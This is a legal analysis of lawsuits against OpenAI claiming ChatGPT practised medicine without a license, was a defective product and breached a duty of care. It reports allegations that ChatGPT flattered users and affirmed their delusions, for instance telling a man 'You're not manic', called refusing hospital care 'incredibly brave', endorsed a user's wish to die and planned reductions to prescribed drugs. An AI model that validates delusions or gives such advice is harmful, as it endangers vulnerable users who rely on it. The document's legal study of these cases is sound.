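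California law already reserved certain titles and phrases for people with health licenses. Assembly Bill 489 makes those rules enforceable against a company that develops or deploys an AI system, if the system uses the reserved terms in its advertising or functionality. It also bans any term, letter or phrase that "indicates or implies" that a licensed human is providing the system's care or advice. Each use counts as a separate violation. Legislative staff called this kind of rule "title protection" in the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). An AI system could therefore give someone a complete and dangerous treatment plan without breaking this law, as long as nothing in its wording suggested that a licensed person was providing it.

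Winters cites Assembly Bill 489 as well as section 2052, but the bill's wording is a problem for him. His lawyers rely on ChatGPT's confident tone and its use of earlier chats, which they compare to a doctor's access to a patient's file. The examples in that part of their complaint do not include a reply in which ChatGPT called itself a doctor. A judge might accept that tone can "imply" a license, but the bill requires a term, letter or phrase that does so.

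Pennsylvania has a much clearer case against Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to customizable characters. State investigators found characters that claimed to be licensed professionals, including psychiatrists. One said it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid license number, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro administration sues Character.AI over fake medical claim*. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on May 1, relies on the state's existing medical licensing act. That act lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof of injury, which private plaintiffs seeking damages must provide.

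Assembly Bill 489 gives enforcement to the boards that license each health profession and to other state enforcement agencies. A board can seek an injunction or restraining order and keeps its other powers. The text does not give injured users a right to sue. The board for doctors is the Medical Board of California, which supported the bill. Its *Legislative Analysis* (December 2025) lists two modest tasks for the board: a newsletter item and, if needed, work with another department on an enforcement code.

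The start date matters because Winters's chats ran from June 2024 to July 2025, before the law existed. California courts presume that a new statute governs only later conduct unless the legislature clearly intended otherwise, and Assembly Bill 489 has no clause on earlier conduct. Plaintiffs could still argue that the bill only clarified existing law, which would let courts apply it to earlier conduct. They could cite the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Health care professions* (2025), which uses the word "clarifies".

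Most of the other legislative papers, however, suggest that Assembly Bill 489 expanded the law. The Assembly's staff wrote that the bill "extends" the existing rules, and the official digest refers to "expanding the scope of existing crimes", which a legislature can't do retroactively. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Health care professions* (2025), existing law explicitly covered only the misrepresentation of individuals or corporations as medical providers. So the bill probably doesn't apply to Winters's chats. It may apply to some of the chats in the epilepsy suit, because the woman died in 2026, but her parents would still need to identify wording that implied a license. Law360 describes their complaint as about a drug schedule, which suggests that section 2052 is the more relevant law.

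### Whether OpenAI can practice medicine through software

Legislators did not write section 2052 with software in mind, so plaintiffs who use it must first argue that ChatGPT's replies count as practicing medicine. Winters's lawyers say they do because the replies contain the substance of a doctor's work: interpreting readings, ruling out conditions and choosing drugs.

The stronger objection is that the statute applies to a "person", and a program isn't one. Plaintiffs can avoid this objection by treating OpenAI as the person and ChatGPT as the means. Calling OpenAI an accomplice wouldn't work, because section 2052 punishes anyone who aids "another" to practice without a license, and if the program isn't a person, there is no other offender to aid. A second objection, that a language model generates text and the user decides whether to act on it, is weak because a doctor's patients also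 decide whether to take the pills. The offense lies in diagnosing or prescribing, whatever the patient does next.

That makes the company the alleged practitioner. California has long barred ordinary corporations from practicing medicine, which assumes that a corporation can practice it. Some legal authority also supports holding owners responsible for treatment they don't personally provide. ILRC's *B&P C 2052*, a guide for immigration lawyers, cites *People v. Perry* (2010), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of the owner of a medical marijuana practice who had treated no patients. But the decision is unpublished, so lawyers generally can't cite it as precedent in California courts. It also concerned a business set up to provide medical services, while ChatGPT answers questions about nearly everything.

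OpenAI's objection about intent looks harder for plaintiffs to overcome than the argument about whether software is a person. Presumably no employee read Winters's questions or chose the answers, and criminal law normally requires a guilty state of mind, or at least serious carelessness, along with the act. Plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI trained the model and knew that people used it for health questions, and that section 2052 contains no word like "knowingly" or "deliberately". But knowing that many users ask about their health is not the same as intending to diagnose one of them. Courts also tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

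Winters also faces a difficulty that a California resident would not, because Section 2052 refers to treating the sick "in this state" and he lives in Florida. Regulators often treat medicine as happening where the patient is. New Jersey, for instance, requires out-of-state doctors to get a New Jersey license before they consult patients there by telemedicine. A federal appeals court upheld that requirement, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*. By that reasoning, any practice of medicine on Winters took place in Florida. His lawyers say the wrongful conduct occurred in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. They can also point out that "in this state" appears in the part of the sentence about treating the sick, not the part about diagnosing.

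### How a licensing offense could support a private claim

Section 2052 is a criminal statute that prosecutors enforce. Its last line preserves "any other remedy provided by law" but doesn't create one. Even if OpenAI violated the statute, plaintiffs therefore need another law that lets them sue over the violation, and Winters uses two.

The first is negligence per se, the argument that OpenAI was careless because it broke a law. California sets out the method in section 669 of its Evidence Code. Winters has to establish four things:

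1. OpenAI violated a statute. He cites section 2052 and, as an alternative, Assembly Bill 489.
2. The violation caused his injury. He says he relied on ChatGPT's advice and put off seeing a doctor.
3. The injury came from the kind of event that the statute aims to prevent, here medical care from someone without a doctor's training.
4. He belongs to the group that the statute protects, here members of the public who seek medical care.

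In California the jury ordinarily decides the first two and the judge the last two. If Winters establishes all four, the law presumes that OpenAI was careless. The company then has to prove that it did what a reasonably careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done. This helps Winters, because in an ordinary negligence case the plaintiff has to prove carelessness. To rebut the presumption, OpenAI would probably offer evidence of its safety testing and of replies that referred users to doctors.

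The presumption supplies a standard of care and is not a claim in itself. Winters's lawyers acknowledge that it requires "an independently viable negligence claim", so they still need to show that OpenAI owed him a duty of care. They are right that the presumption doesn't depend on whether section 2052 lets private people sue.

A second objection is that the lack of a license did not cause Winters's injury, even if bad advice may have, since a licensed doctor could have given the same advice. New York's highest court took that view in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), in which a patient said a chiropractor without a medical license had paralyzed her. The court held that breaking the licensing law was not in itself evidence of negligence, and that she had to prove the treatment was careless or unskilled. New York's legislature later changed the rule, and the case never bound California, but it remains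 a good statement of OpenAI's position. Winters can answer that the state requires licenses because untrained people give bad advice, and his account includes a diagnosis that his doctors rejected. He would then need experts to explain what a competent doctor would have told him, which is much of what negligence per se was supposed to spare him from proving.

### Comparison with the suicide cases

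The negligence per se claims in the suicide suits rest on section 401 of the Penal Code, which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. The families can easily meet the last two requirements for negligence per se, because section 401 is meant to prevent suicide and to protect people like those who died. It is harder for them to show that any aid, advice or encouragement was deliberate.

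Zane Shamblin's parents rely on ChatGPT's design to meet section 401's intent requirement. They allege that OpenAI built the product to act as an unlicensed confidant or therapist, to keep talking to suicidal users instead of disengaging, and to validate their suicidal thinking, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Keeping users talking may be a deliberate choice, but it isn't the same as deliberately encouraging a suicide. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company after their son killed himself while listening to Osbourne's music. A California appeals court ruled against them, holding that section 401 requires active and intentional participation in the events leading to the suicide.

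The families can distinguish that case because Osbourne sang the same words to everyone, whereas ChatGPT allegedly answered one user's messages about his own plans. That makes "participation" easier to show, but they still have to identify a person at OpenAI, or a company decision, with the required intent. Rosenthal and Winters have a different problem because the meaning of "practices medicine" is in dispute, unlike the meaning of suicide.

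### The Unfair Competition Law

Winters also sues under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that OpenAI's practices were unlawful, unfair and fraudulent. A plaintiff can base an "unlawful" claim on a violation of almost any other law, including one that private people can't enforce directly, and largely avoids having to prove anyone's state of mind. Winters can't win damages on this claim, only court orders and restitution, meaning the return of money or property.

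He also has to show that he lost money or property because of the practice. In this part of the complaint, his lawyers say he gave OpenAI valuable personal data, but whether that counts as lost property is open to dispute. In a footnote elsewhere, they mention that he bought a ChatGPT Plus subscription in June 2025. The fee would be a safer basis for the claim because it is plainly money, although he had used the product for a year before paying.

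He argues that OpenAI's conduct was "unfair" because it defeated the public policy behind licensing, even if it broke no licensing statute. A judge who finds section 2052 too old or too narrow to cover chatbots could still consider this argument. To establish that the conduct was "fraudulent", he has to show that ChatGPT's replies were likely to deceive reasonable consumers into thinking it was qualified to give medical advice.

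In the same part of the complaint, Winters's lawyers accuse OpenAI of unlicensed psychotherapy, a claim that may interest Rosenthal more than the rest of Winters's case. They cite section 2903 of the Business and Professions Code and describe psychotherapy as the use of psychological methods to help someone change feelings, attitudes and behaviors that are "ineffectual or maladaptive". They leave out the definition's requirement of "a professional relationship", without which it would cover much of the ordinary support friends give each other. Advocate's *ChatGPT will see you now*, an article in a lawyers' magazine, goes further and calls chatbots "unlicensed digital therapists" when they generate medical advice on conditions such as depression or anxiety. That would include general information, which section 2052 does not prohibit.

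### Disclaimers and ChatGPT Health

OpenAI's reply to Winters and to Sam Nelson's parents, that ChatGPT doesn't replace medical professionals, is of limited help to the company. A person who diagnoses someone after saying he isn't a doctor has still made a diagnosis, and section 2052 makes no exception for that disclosure. Disclaimers do help against a claim that ChatGPT posed as a doctor or deceived consumers. They could also help OpenAI show that it took reasonable care.

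California has an exemption, in sections 2053.5 and 2053.6, for unlicensed practitioners of alternative medicine who tell clients that they have no medical license and who avoid certain risky acts, such as recommending that a patient stop a prescribed drug. Winters's lawyers argue that OpenAI can't use the exemption, partly because it never disclosed that GPT-4o was unlicensed. They also write that OpenAI "did not" commit two of the forbidden acts, which must be a drafting slip, because committing them would disqualify the company. The parents in the epilepsy suit could more easily argue that OpenAI committed a forbidden act, since they allege that ChatGPT planned their daughter's reduction of a prescribed drug.

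Winters's lawyers mention only one standing label, a general notice that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" and that users should check important information. They allege that specific advice to see a professional became rarer as he used ChatGPT more and then "disappeared". Their own account doesn't quite support that word, because in June 2025 ChatGPT mentioned discussing two feared diseases with a neurologist and said certain drugs could help "with a skilled provider". The better argument is that other replies undercut these reminders. When Winters wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, ChatGPT allegedly called his choice "incredibly brave".

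OpenAI changed its usage rules on October 29, 2025, three months after Winters's embolism. Winters's lawyers say the old rules prohibited people from using ChatGPT to give medical advice to others, and the new ones also prohibit using it to get personalized medical advice without a licensed professional. They present this as a fundamental shift. The change suggests that OpenAI recognizes the difference between information and personal advice, but California generally doesn't let plaintiffs use later precautions to prove earlier negligence. And because the rule governs users, it isn't evidence of how ChatGPT responds when someone breaks it.

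OpenAI has, however, promoted ChatGPT for health. In August 2024 it wrote that models like GPT-4o "can widen access to health-related information", and in the same document it acknowledged that health and medical uses needed more research. Winters's lawyers treat this as evidence that OpenAI invited people to seek medical advice, though the quoted sentence mentions only information, which is lawful to provide. The lawyers also say OpenAI has acknowledged more than 230 million weekly users who want medical advice, but elsewhere in the complaint they put the number at hundreds of millions a day.

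ChatGPT Health, a medical version of the chatbot, is harder to reconcile with the disclaimers. OpenAI launched it in January 2026 as "a dedicated experience", according to Fox News' *Parents sue OpenAI after son's suicide, alleging ChatGPT encouraged him*. Users can upload medical records and receive personalized health advice, according to Pain News Network. OpenAI says the product is meant "to support, not replace, medical care", but a service that advises people based on their own medical records is not much like an encyclopedia. Winters and Sam Nelson's parents both want a court to halt ChatGPT Health.

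Winters and Nelson used ChatGPT before the launch, so it could not have influenced them. It would matter more to a plaintiff who used ChatGPT for health advice in 2026, because OpenAI was by then offering personal health advice as a product. The company would find it harder to argue that such use was unintended.

Winters's lawyers also cite a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* that tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 sets of conditions, for a total of 960 responses. By the lawyers' account, the product missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies, and its crisis alerts became less reliable as the danger grew. Winters used a different product, so the study is weak evidence about the replies he received. It also supports the claim that ChatGPT Health is unsafe more than the claim that OpenAI needs a license to run it, because section 2052 applies to correct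 advice too.

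## ChatGPT as a defective product and OpenAI's duty of care

Most plaintiffs claim that OpenAI sold a defective product, failed to warn people about it and designed it carelessly. These claims don't depend on licensing law. The National Law Review describes the coordinated suits as part of a growing number of cases that rely on these traditional theories. Courts developed the theories for machines, vehicles and medicines, and it isn't obvious that they fit a chatbot.

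### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Strict product liability makes a company pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, even if it took every reasonable precaution. It applies only to products. In October 2026, OpenAI told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Michael Lines's lawyers seem to have expected this argument, because they call GPT-4o a "mass-market product and/or product-like software".

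OpenAI's best precedent is probably the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which is unrelated to Scott Winters's suit. Two mushroom enthusiasts became critically ill and needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. Applying California law, the court ruled for Putnam. It reasoned that the ideas in a book are not a product, though its paper and print may be. The judges worried that people would stop sharing useful knowledge if they had to pay for every harmful mistake, however careful they had been. They also refused to make an exception for how-to books about dangerous activities, because they saw no workable way to separate those from other books.

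The same opinion also gives plaintiffs some support. The Ninth Circuit accepted other courts' treatment of aeronautical charts as products and compared a chart to a compass, which can be defective because it points a hiker the wrong way. The judges added that "software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be another example. That was a passing remark in 1991 and did not affect the court's decision.

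Plaintiffs therefore try to present ChatGPT as a product like a compass. They blame its memory, the questions that end its replies, and its lack of an automatic cutoff, which are features of the software regardless of topic. OpenAI can answer that any harm from these features came through the words ChatGPT produced. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that a judge in a case against Character.AI accepted strict liability for defects in the app but not for "ideas or expressions within the app".

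One way to apply that distinction is to ask whether a plaintiff can describe the defect without quoting ChatGPT's replies. Lines's complaint that GPT-4o never ended a conversation meets this test. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it comes partly from OpenAI's choice of training signals, which looks like design, but shows only in what the model writes. Rosenthal would have the most trouble, because bad advice about psychiatric treatment is much like bad advice about mushrooms.

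He could point out that ChatGPT generated its replies for him, while every reader of the mushroom guide got the same text. OpenAI also trained the model, whereas Putnam only distributed someone else's book. Those differences matter for negligence, but they don't fully overcome the court's reasoning on strict liability, which protected ideas themselves, regardless of who wrote them.

California's state courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of California law, and they have not settled whether software is a product. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a San Diego judge tentatively let a strict liability claim over the Uber app survive a demurrer because the plaintiffs had alleged that the app was a product, which was enough at that stage. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for treating social media features as products, says the courts are "at a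 crossroads". It cites a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. The verdict is encouraging for people suing OpenAI, but it doesn't settle whether software is a product, because a negligence claim doesn't require one.

### Design defect

If a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs still have to show that its design was defective. The rules come from the California Supreme Court's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting lumber on sloping ground with a high-lift loader when the load seemed to tip. He jumped clear, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilizing arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The jury found for the defendants, but the Supreme Court reversed because the trial judge had defined a defect too narrowly. It held that a plaintiff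 can prove a design defect in either of two ways:

- Under the consumer expectations test, the plaintiff proves that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
- Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury. The maker then loses unless it proves that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

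The tests are alternatives. A product can fail the first even if its benefits outweigh its risks, according to the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*. Lines's lawyers say a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to encourage delusions during a mental health crisis. Adam Raine's parents also rely on consumer expectations, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

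The consumer expectations test has limits. The court in *Barker* recognized that consumers often have no idea how safe a product could be. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), it reserved the test for cases that jurors can judge from users' everyday experience. OpenAI can argue that in early 2025 few people had settled expectations about how a chatbot would handle mania. Lines can reply that nobody needs engineering knowledge to expect that a general-purpose assistant won't confirm a man's belief that he is Jesus Christ.

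### The risk-benefit test applied to one feature

Allan Brooks's suit is useful for applying the second test because he explicitly told ChatGPT that his brother thought he was manic. Brooks, who runs a recruiting business in Ontario, had no earlier signs of mental illness, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc.* In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Within weeks he believed he had invented a kind of math that could break the encryption protecting global payments. On May 19 he wrote that his brother thought he was experiencing "some sort of mania". ChatGPT allegedly acknowledged that his behavior looked wild from the outside, but told him, "You're not manic. You're not delusional." It offered to help him write a simpler version of his story for his brother. He says he spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days.

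The challenged feature is that ChatGPT continued the conversation and kept affirming the belief after a warning sign of mania. If Brooks can show that this contributed to his injury, the jury would weigh several factors that the California Supreme Court listed: how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would cost, and what consumers would lose by it.

The gravity of the danger favors the plaintiffs. Brooks says the episode damaged his career, finances and relationships, and Lines nearly died.

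The likelihood of harm is less clear. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In Lines's complaint, Tech Justice Law applies that rate to 800 million users and gets about 800,000 people a week, but the correct figure is 560,000. Both figures include people who would have been ill without ChatGPT. The lawyers also cite OpenAI's finding that models newer than the one Lines used behaved as intended in only 27% of challenging mental health conversations. They infer that GPT-4o probably failed in about 73% of "critical" ones. That inference goes too far, because a test of challenging conversations doesn't show how often a model fails across all conversations with people who are unwell. But 27% is still a poor result, and Brooks's conversation was a challenging one.

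Lines's lawyers propose a safer design in which ChatGPT automatically ends dangerous conversations and refuses questions about suicide methods in a way that users can't get around. They say OpenAI already blocks requests that infringe copyright. The comparison is weak because a request for a copyrighted book is much easier to recognize than mania. The court order they seek also wouldn't have helped Brooks, because it would require ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm or suicide methods, and he was talking about mathematics.

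A better alternative for someone like Brooks is a model that stops endorsing the belief, tells him it can't confirm the discovery, and suggests that he rest and see a doctor. Lines has some evidence that OpenAI could have built this. On October 30, 2025, he asked ChatGPT to let him "speak with the I AM", and GPT-4o allegedly replied that it couldn't "role-play or impersonate a divine being". Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced improvements to its handling of such conversations. The reply therefore shows only what was possible by October, though his lawyers say it proves that OpenAI had the tools "all along".

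Still, the reply is more useful for strict liability than for negligence. Jurors applying the risk-benefit test may judge a design with hindsight. The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule against using later precautions to prove negligence doesn't apply to strict liability. So a jury might consider OpenAI's October changes on the design defect claim even if it couldn't use them to find the company negligent.

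Brooks has evidence from a competing product. When he described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, it allegedly put the chance that they were true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". But he asked Gemini in a new conversation, and OpenAI says ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges. A fairer comparison would give Gemini the same three weeks of messages.

The last factor is what other users would lose. If a detector wrongly flagged only 1% of the people who show no signs of psychosis or mania, it would cut off about 8 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 14 for every person who does show signs. They would include novelists, people with bipolar disorder asking about their own illness, and people with ordinary religious questions. Lines himself asked one in February 2025, about whether Mormon scripture calls Christ the son of man. A cutoff might also leave someone in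 crisis with nobody to talk to. The defendants in *Barker* similarly argued that seat belts would stop an operator from getting out in an emergency.

The milder alternative, training the model not to endorse delusions, burdens other users much less than an automatic cutoff does, since a user whom ChatGPT wrongly suspects of mania is only briefly delayed and perhaps annoyed. But the plaintiffs can more easily describe a cutoff as a product feature. The training changes what the model says, and OpenAI will again reply that words are not a product.

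If the plaintiffs overcome that reply, OpenAI would have to prove that the benefits of the challenged design outweigh its risks, and it could not rely only on ChatGPT's general usefulness. Telling a man who reports possible mania that he isn't manic seems to have little benefit.

### Failure to warn

A maker can also be strictly liable for selling a well-designed product without an adequate warning. It must warn of dangers it knew about or could have known about from the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time of sale. Lines's lawyers say OpenAI gave no warning about emotional dependency, the limits of its safety features or the particular danger to people with mental illness. The notice that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" doesn't give these warnings, because most people who read it would expect an occasional wrong fact rather than weeks of support for a delusion.

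What OpenAI knew, and when, will matter a good deal. Lines's lawyers cite objections from OpenAI's safety staff before the May 2024 launch. They also quote Altman saying that many people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet." OpenAI published its research linking emotional use of ChatGPT to loneliness on March 21, 2025. That was less than three weeks before Lines told ChatGPT about his suicide attempt and about two months before Brooks mentioned his brother's fears, so the research helps Brooks's case slightly more. The estimates of psychosis and mania came out in October, too late to help either man's case, though discovery may show that OpenAI had similar numbers earlier. Because OpenAI can show a new notice to every user within days, plaintiffs can argue that its duty to warn continued after the launch.

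The mushroom case helps OpenAI less here. The Ninth Circuit refused to make Putnam print a warning because the publisher would first have had to check the whole book to know what to warn about. According to Lines, OpenAI's moderation software already scores every message for risk as the user sends it. If so, OpenAI can't easily argue that having to give warnings would force it to start checking.

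The plaintiffs must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Brooks has a fairly good argument, because he says he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and a warning would have given him the kind of information he was looking for. Lines also told ChatGPT he was worried that he was "in a crazy delusion", but a standard notice may not have meant much to him by then. His lawyers add that a warning would have prompted his family and friends to monitor his use. That seems doubtful, because a notice inside the app would have reached only him, and his family didn't know how much he depended on ChatGPT.

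Lines brings a separate negligence claim on the same facts. That claim depends on whether a reasonably careful technology company would have given the warning, so OpenAI could defend itself with evidence of its own precautions and ordinary industry practice.

### Where a duty of care comes from

The plaintiffs can fall back on negligence if a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product. They would have to prove that OpenAI owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A judge decides whether the duty exists.

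Under section 1714 of California's Civil Code, people generally have to use ordinary care not to injure others. They generally have no duty to protect someone from a danger they didn't create, unless they have a special relationship with that person, as a hospital has with its patients. How the plaintiffs describe OpenAI's conduct therefore matters. Lines can rely on the ordinary duty if ChatGPT pushed him toward suicide, but he probably needs to show a special relationship if it only failed to send him to a doctor.

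The main obstacle to that second kind of claim is the California Supreme Court's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of the church, had talked to its pastors about his depression. In March 1979 he took an overdose. In the hospital he told two pastors that he was sorry he had not succeeded, and they did not pass this on. He killed himself on April 1. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist, and a lower appeals court agreed that counselors without professional training have a duty to refer suicidal people to someone qualified.

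The Supreme Court rejected that duty 5–2, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Blaming Suicide on Clergy Malpractice Killed*. It said that California courts had required people to prevent a suicide only where a special relationship existed, and that the pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings. Foreseeing a suicide was not enough to create the duty. The link between the pastors' conduct and his death was also weak, since five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined him in his last weeks and his parents had turned down hospital treatment. The court feared that a duty to refer would discourage volunteers from counseling people, and might discourage people from seeking help if they thought confiding in someone could lead to involuntary commitment.

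OpenAI can use much of this reasoning. The ruling covers secular as well as religious counseling, and OpenAI has even less control over a user's surroundings than a pastor does. The concern about discouraging people from confiding applies directly to the plaintiffs' proposal that OpenAI flag troubling chats for human review, since some people talk to a chatbot about suicide because no human is reading.

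Other parts of the reasoning don't fit OpenAI. The court wanted to protect "voluntary, noncommercial" help, but Lines was paying for a subscription. The court was also reluctant to judge religious teaching. Two California Supreme Court justices thought that even the church owed a duty, partly because it employed about 50 counselors rather than having a few pastors give occasional advice. They would presumably have been even less willing to excuse a company with hundreds of millions of users from that duty.

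More important, the evidence showed that the pastors had encouraged Nally to keep seeing his doctors. Lines alleges that ChatGPT instead endorsed his decision to die. His lawyers would do best to base the negligence claim on those replies and the shortened safety testing, and to rely less on the missing referral.

The shooting cases involve a different question, whether OpenAI owes a duty to people who never used ChatGPT. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the Florida State University gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI will have a harder time making this argument about Lines, who allegedly told ChatGPT that he had taken enough pills to die.

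### Negligent undertaking

Under the rule on negligent undertaking, a person who has no duty to help but takes on a task that others need for their safety must carry it out with reasonable care. A plaintiff could use this rule to get around *Nally* by arguing that OpenAI took on the job of supporting people in crisis when it built systems to detect them and advertised its safeguards. The court in *Winter* accepted that a publisher could assume a duty to check its books.

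The negligent undertaking claim in Lines is against Altman alone and concerns the weeks before the launch of GPT-4o, not the conversations. Tech Justice Law alleges that OpenAI owed consumers a duty to make its product safe and had assigned teams to the work, and that Altman then took over and ordered them to finish within days. On this theory, he took on OpenAI's duty and performed it carelessly.

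The claim doesn't avoid *Nally*, because it assumes that OpenAI already owed consumers a duty. It also requires Altman to have stepped outside his normal role, but the same complaint describes him as the chief executive who "personally directed" safety policy. Part of the claim seems to come from the suit over Sam Nelson, since it blames the rushed testing for "Sam's death".

### Whether the companion chatbot law covers ChatGPT

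In *Nally*, the court relied partly on the fact that legislators had never required people to take active steps to prevent a suicide outside a hospital. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, imposes such a requirement on operators of "companion chatbots". They must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

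The law probably covers ChatGPT. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. GPT-4o's warmth and memory fit this definition well. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, but people use ChatGPT for far more. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads the law the same way, and says that outside the exceptions a chatbot's purpose doesn't affect whether it qualifies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls the definition slightly broader than New York's.

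OpenAI's best counterargument comes from a California Legislature analysis of the bill, which contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with services like Replika that companies market as companions. This suggests that legislators meant to cover the companion services. But courts start with the words of a statute and usually turn to such analyses only when the words are unclear. Here the phrase "capable of" is easy to satisfy, and the definition doesn't mention marketing.

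Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law also preserves duties under other laws, so OpenAI can't argue that complying with this one is enough to defeat a negligence claim.

The law came too late for most of the current plaintiffs. Raine, Lines and Brooks all used ChatGPT in 2025 or earlier. The law also deals with suicide and self-harm, not with delusions or bad medical advice, so it would not have required ChatGPT to do anything when Brooks mentioned mania. It could help Rosenthal only if he expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in 2026. There is some doubt whether it covers users abroad, such as Mathias Habib, whose father spoke to KQED from Lebanon for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. The law defines an operator as someone who offers the service to a user in California, but it does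 not expressly limit lawsuits to Californians.

The statute's indirect effect may be larger. A judge deciding whether to recognize a duty of care considers how heavy a burden it would impose, and OpenAI would find it hard to call crisis referrals an unreasonable burden now that the statute requires them.

### Comparison with the unlicensed-practice theory

Product and negligence claims suit people such as Brooks and Jacob Irwin, whose conversations had little to do with medicine. These claims also avoid the dispute over whether a company can practice medicine through software. They make OpenAI's decisions about training, testing and launch dates central to the case, so plaintiffs have a good reason to demand the internal records. Under the risk-benefit test, OpenAI also has to prove the technical points an injured user is least able to investigate.

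Under the unlicensed-practice theory, the advice itself is the violation, so a plaintiff doesn't have to show that ChatGPT is a product, separate its features from its words, or propose a better design. *Winter* also applies less naturally, because the mushroom book in that case didn't diagnose individual readers.

The theory might also help with the duty of care, which Rosenthal has to establish even if he relies on negligence per se. The court in *Nally* distinguished the pastors from psychiatrists, who do owe their patients a professional duty, and noted that the pastors never presented themselves as medical or psychiatric counselors. If Rosenthal can show that ChatGPT in effect treated him, his case would look more like a patient's claim against a psychiatrist, though OpenAI would reply that a chatbot can't have patients.

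Plaintiffs can use both theories, and Lines does. His licensing claim relies mainly on what ChatGPT told him about nerve pain and his medication for it, including that the pain was a "good sign". That advice is hard to connect to a suicide attempt during a religious delusion, so the product claims fit his injury better. The licensing theory seems to fit Rosenthal's case better, because the disputed advice and his crisis both concerned his mental health. For a product claim, he would have to identify a feature of ChatGPT to blame as well as the advice.

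## Whether ChatGPT caused the injury

Even if a court accepts one of these theories, each plaintiff has to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused the injury. That raises the questions of whether a chatbot can bring on or worsen psychosis, mania or suicidal acts (general causation) and whether ChatGPT did so in the injured person (specific causation).

Plaintiffs will need expert witnesses on both. In *Jones v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), a suit over birth control pills and cancer, a California appeals court required expert testimony that the alleged cause was medically probable, not merely possible.

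### The substantial-factor test

California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It has to be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Conduct normally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

Causation depends on whether the injury would have happened if OpenAI had behaved properly, which isn't always the same as whether it would have happened without ChatGPT. Jacob Irwin, who came to believe he had discovered faster-than-light travel, blames the chatbot's flattery. His lawyers have to persuade a jury that he would have stayed well, or become less ill, if its replies had cast doubt on his physics. For Rosenthal, the comparison is probably with a chatbot that gave general information and left his treatment to a doctor.

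Other standard instructions cover people who were already ill or vulnerable. A defendant must pay in full for harm to an unusually susceptible person, even if a healthy person would not have been hurt. But a defendant who made an existing condition worse pays only for the worsening. If Michael Lines's bipolar disorder was under control when his religious conversations with ChatGPT began, OpenAI could owe him for the whole episode. If he was already manic, his experts would have to estimate how much worse the chats made his mania.

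The plaintiff in *DeCruise*, a student, had a breakdown that he blames on ChatGPT, and hospital doctors diagnosed him with bipolar disorder. OpenAI can argue that the illness was emerging on its own, since it often first appears in early adulthood. He can answer that people may be vulnerable to the disorder for years without having an episode, and that ChatGPT triggered his.

### Case reports and health records

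*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional in California who had depression, anxiety and attention deficit disorder but no earlier psychosis or mania. Short of sleep after a long shift on call, she asked GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. It warned that it could never replace him but also said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic drugs, and she went home after seven days.

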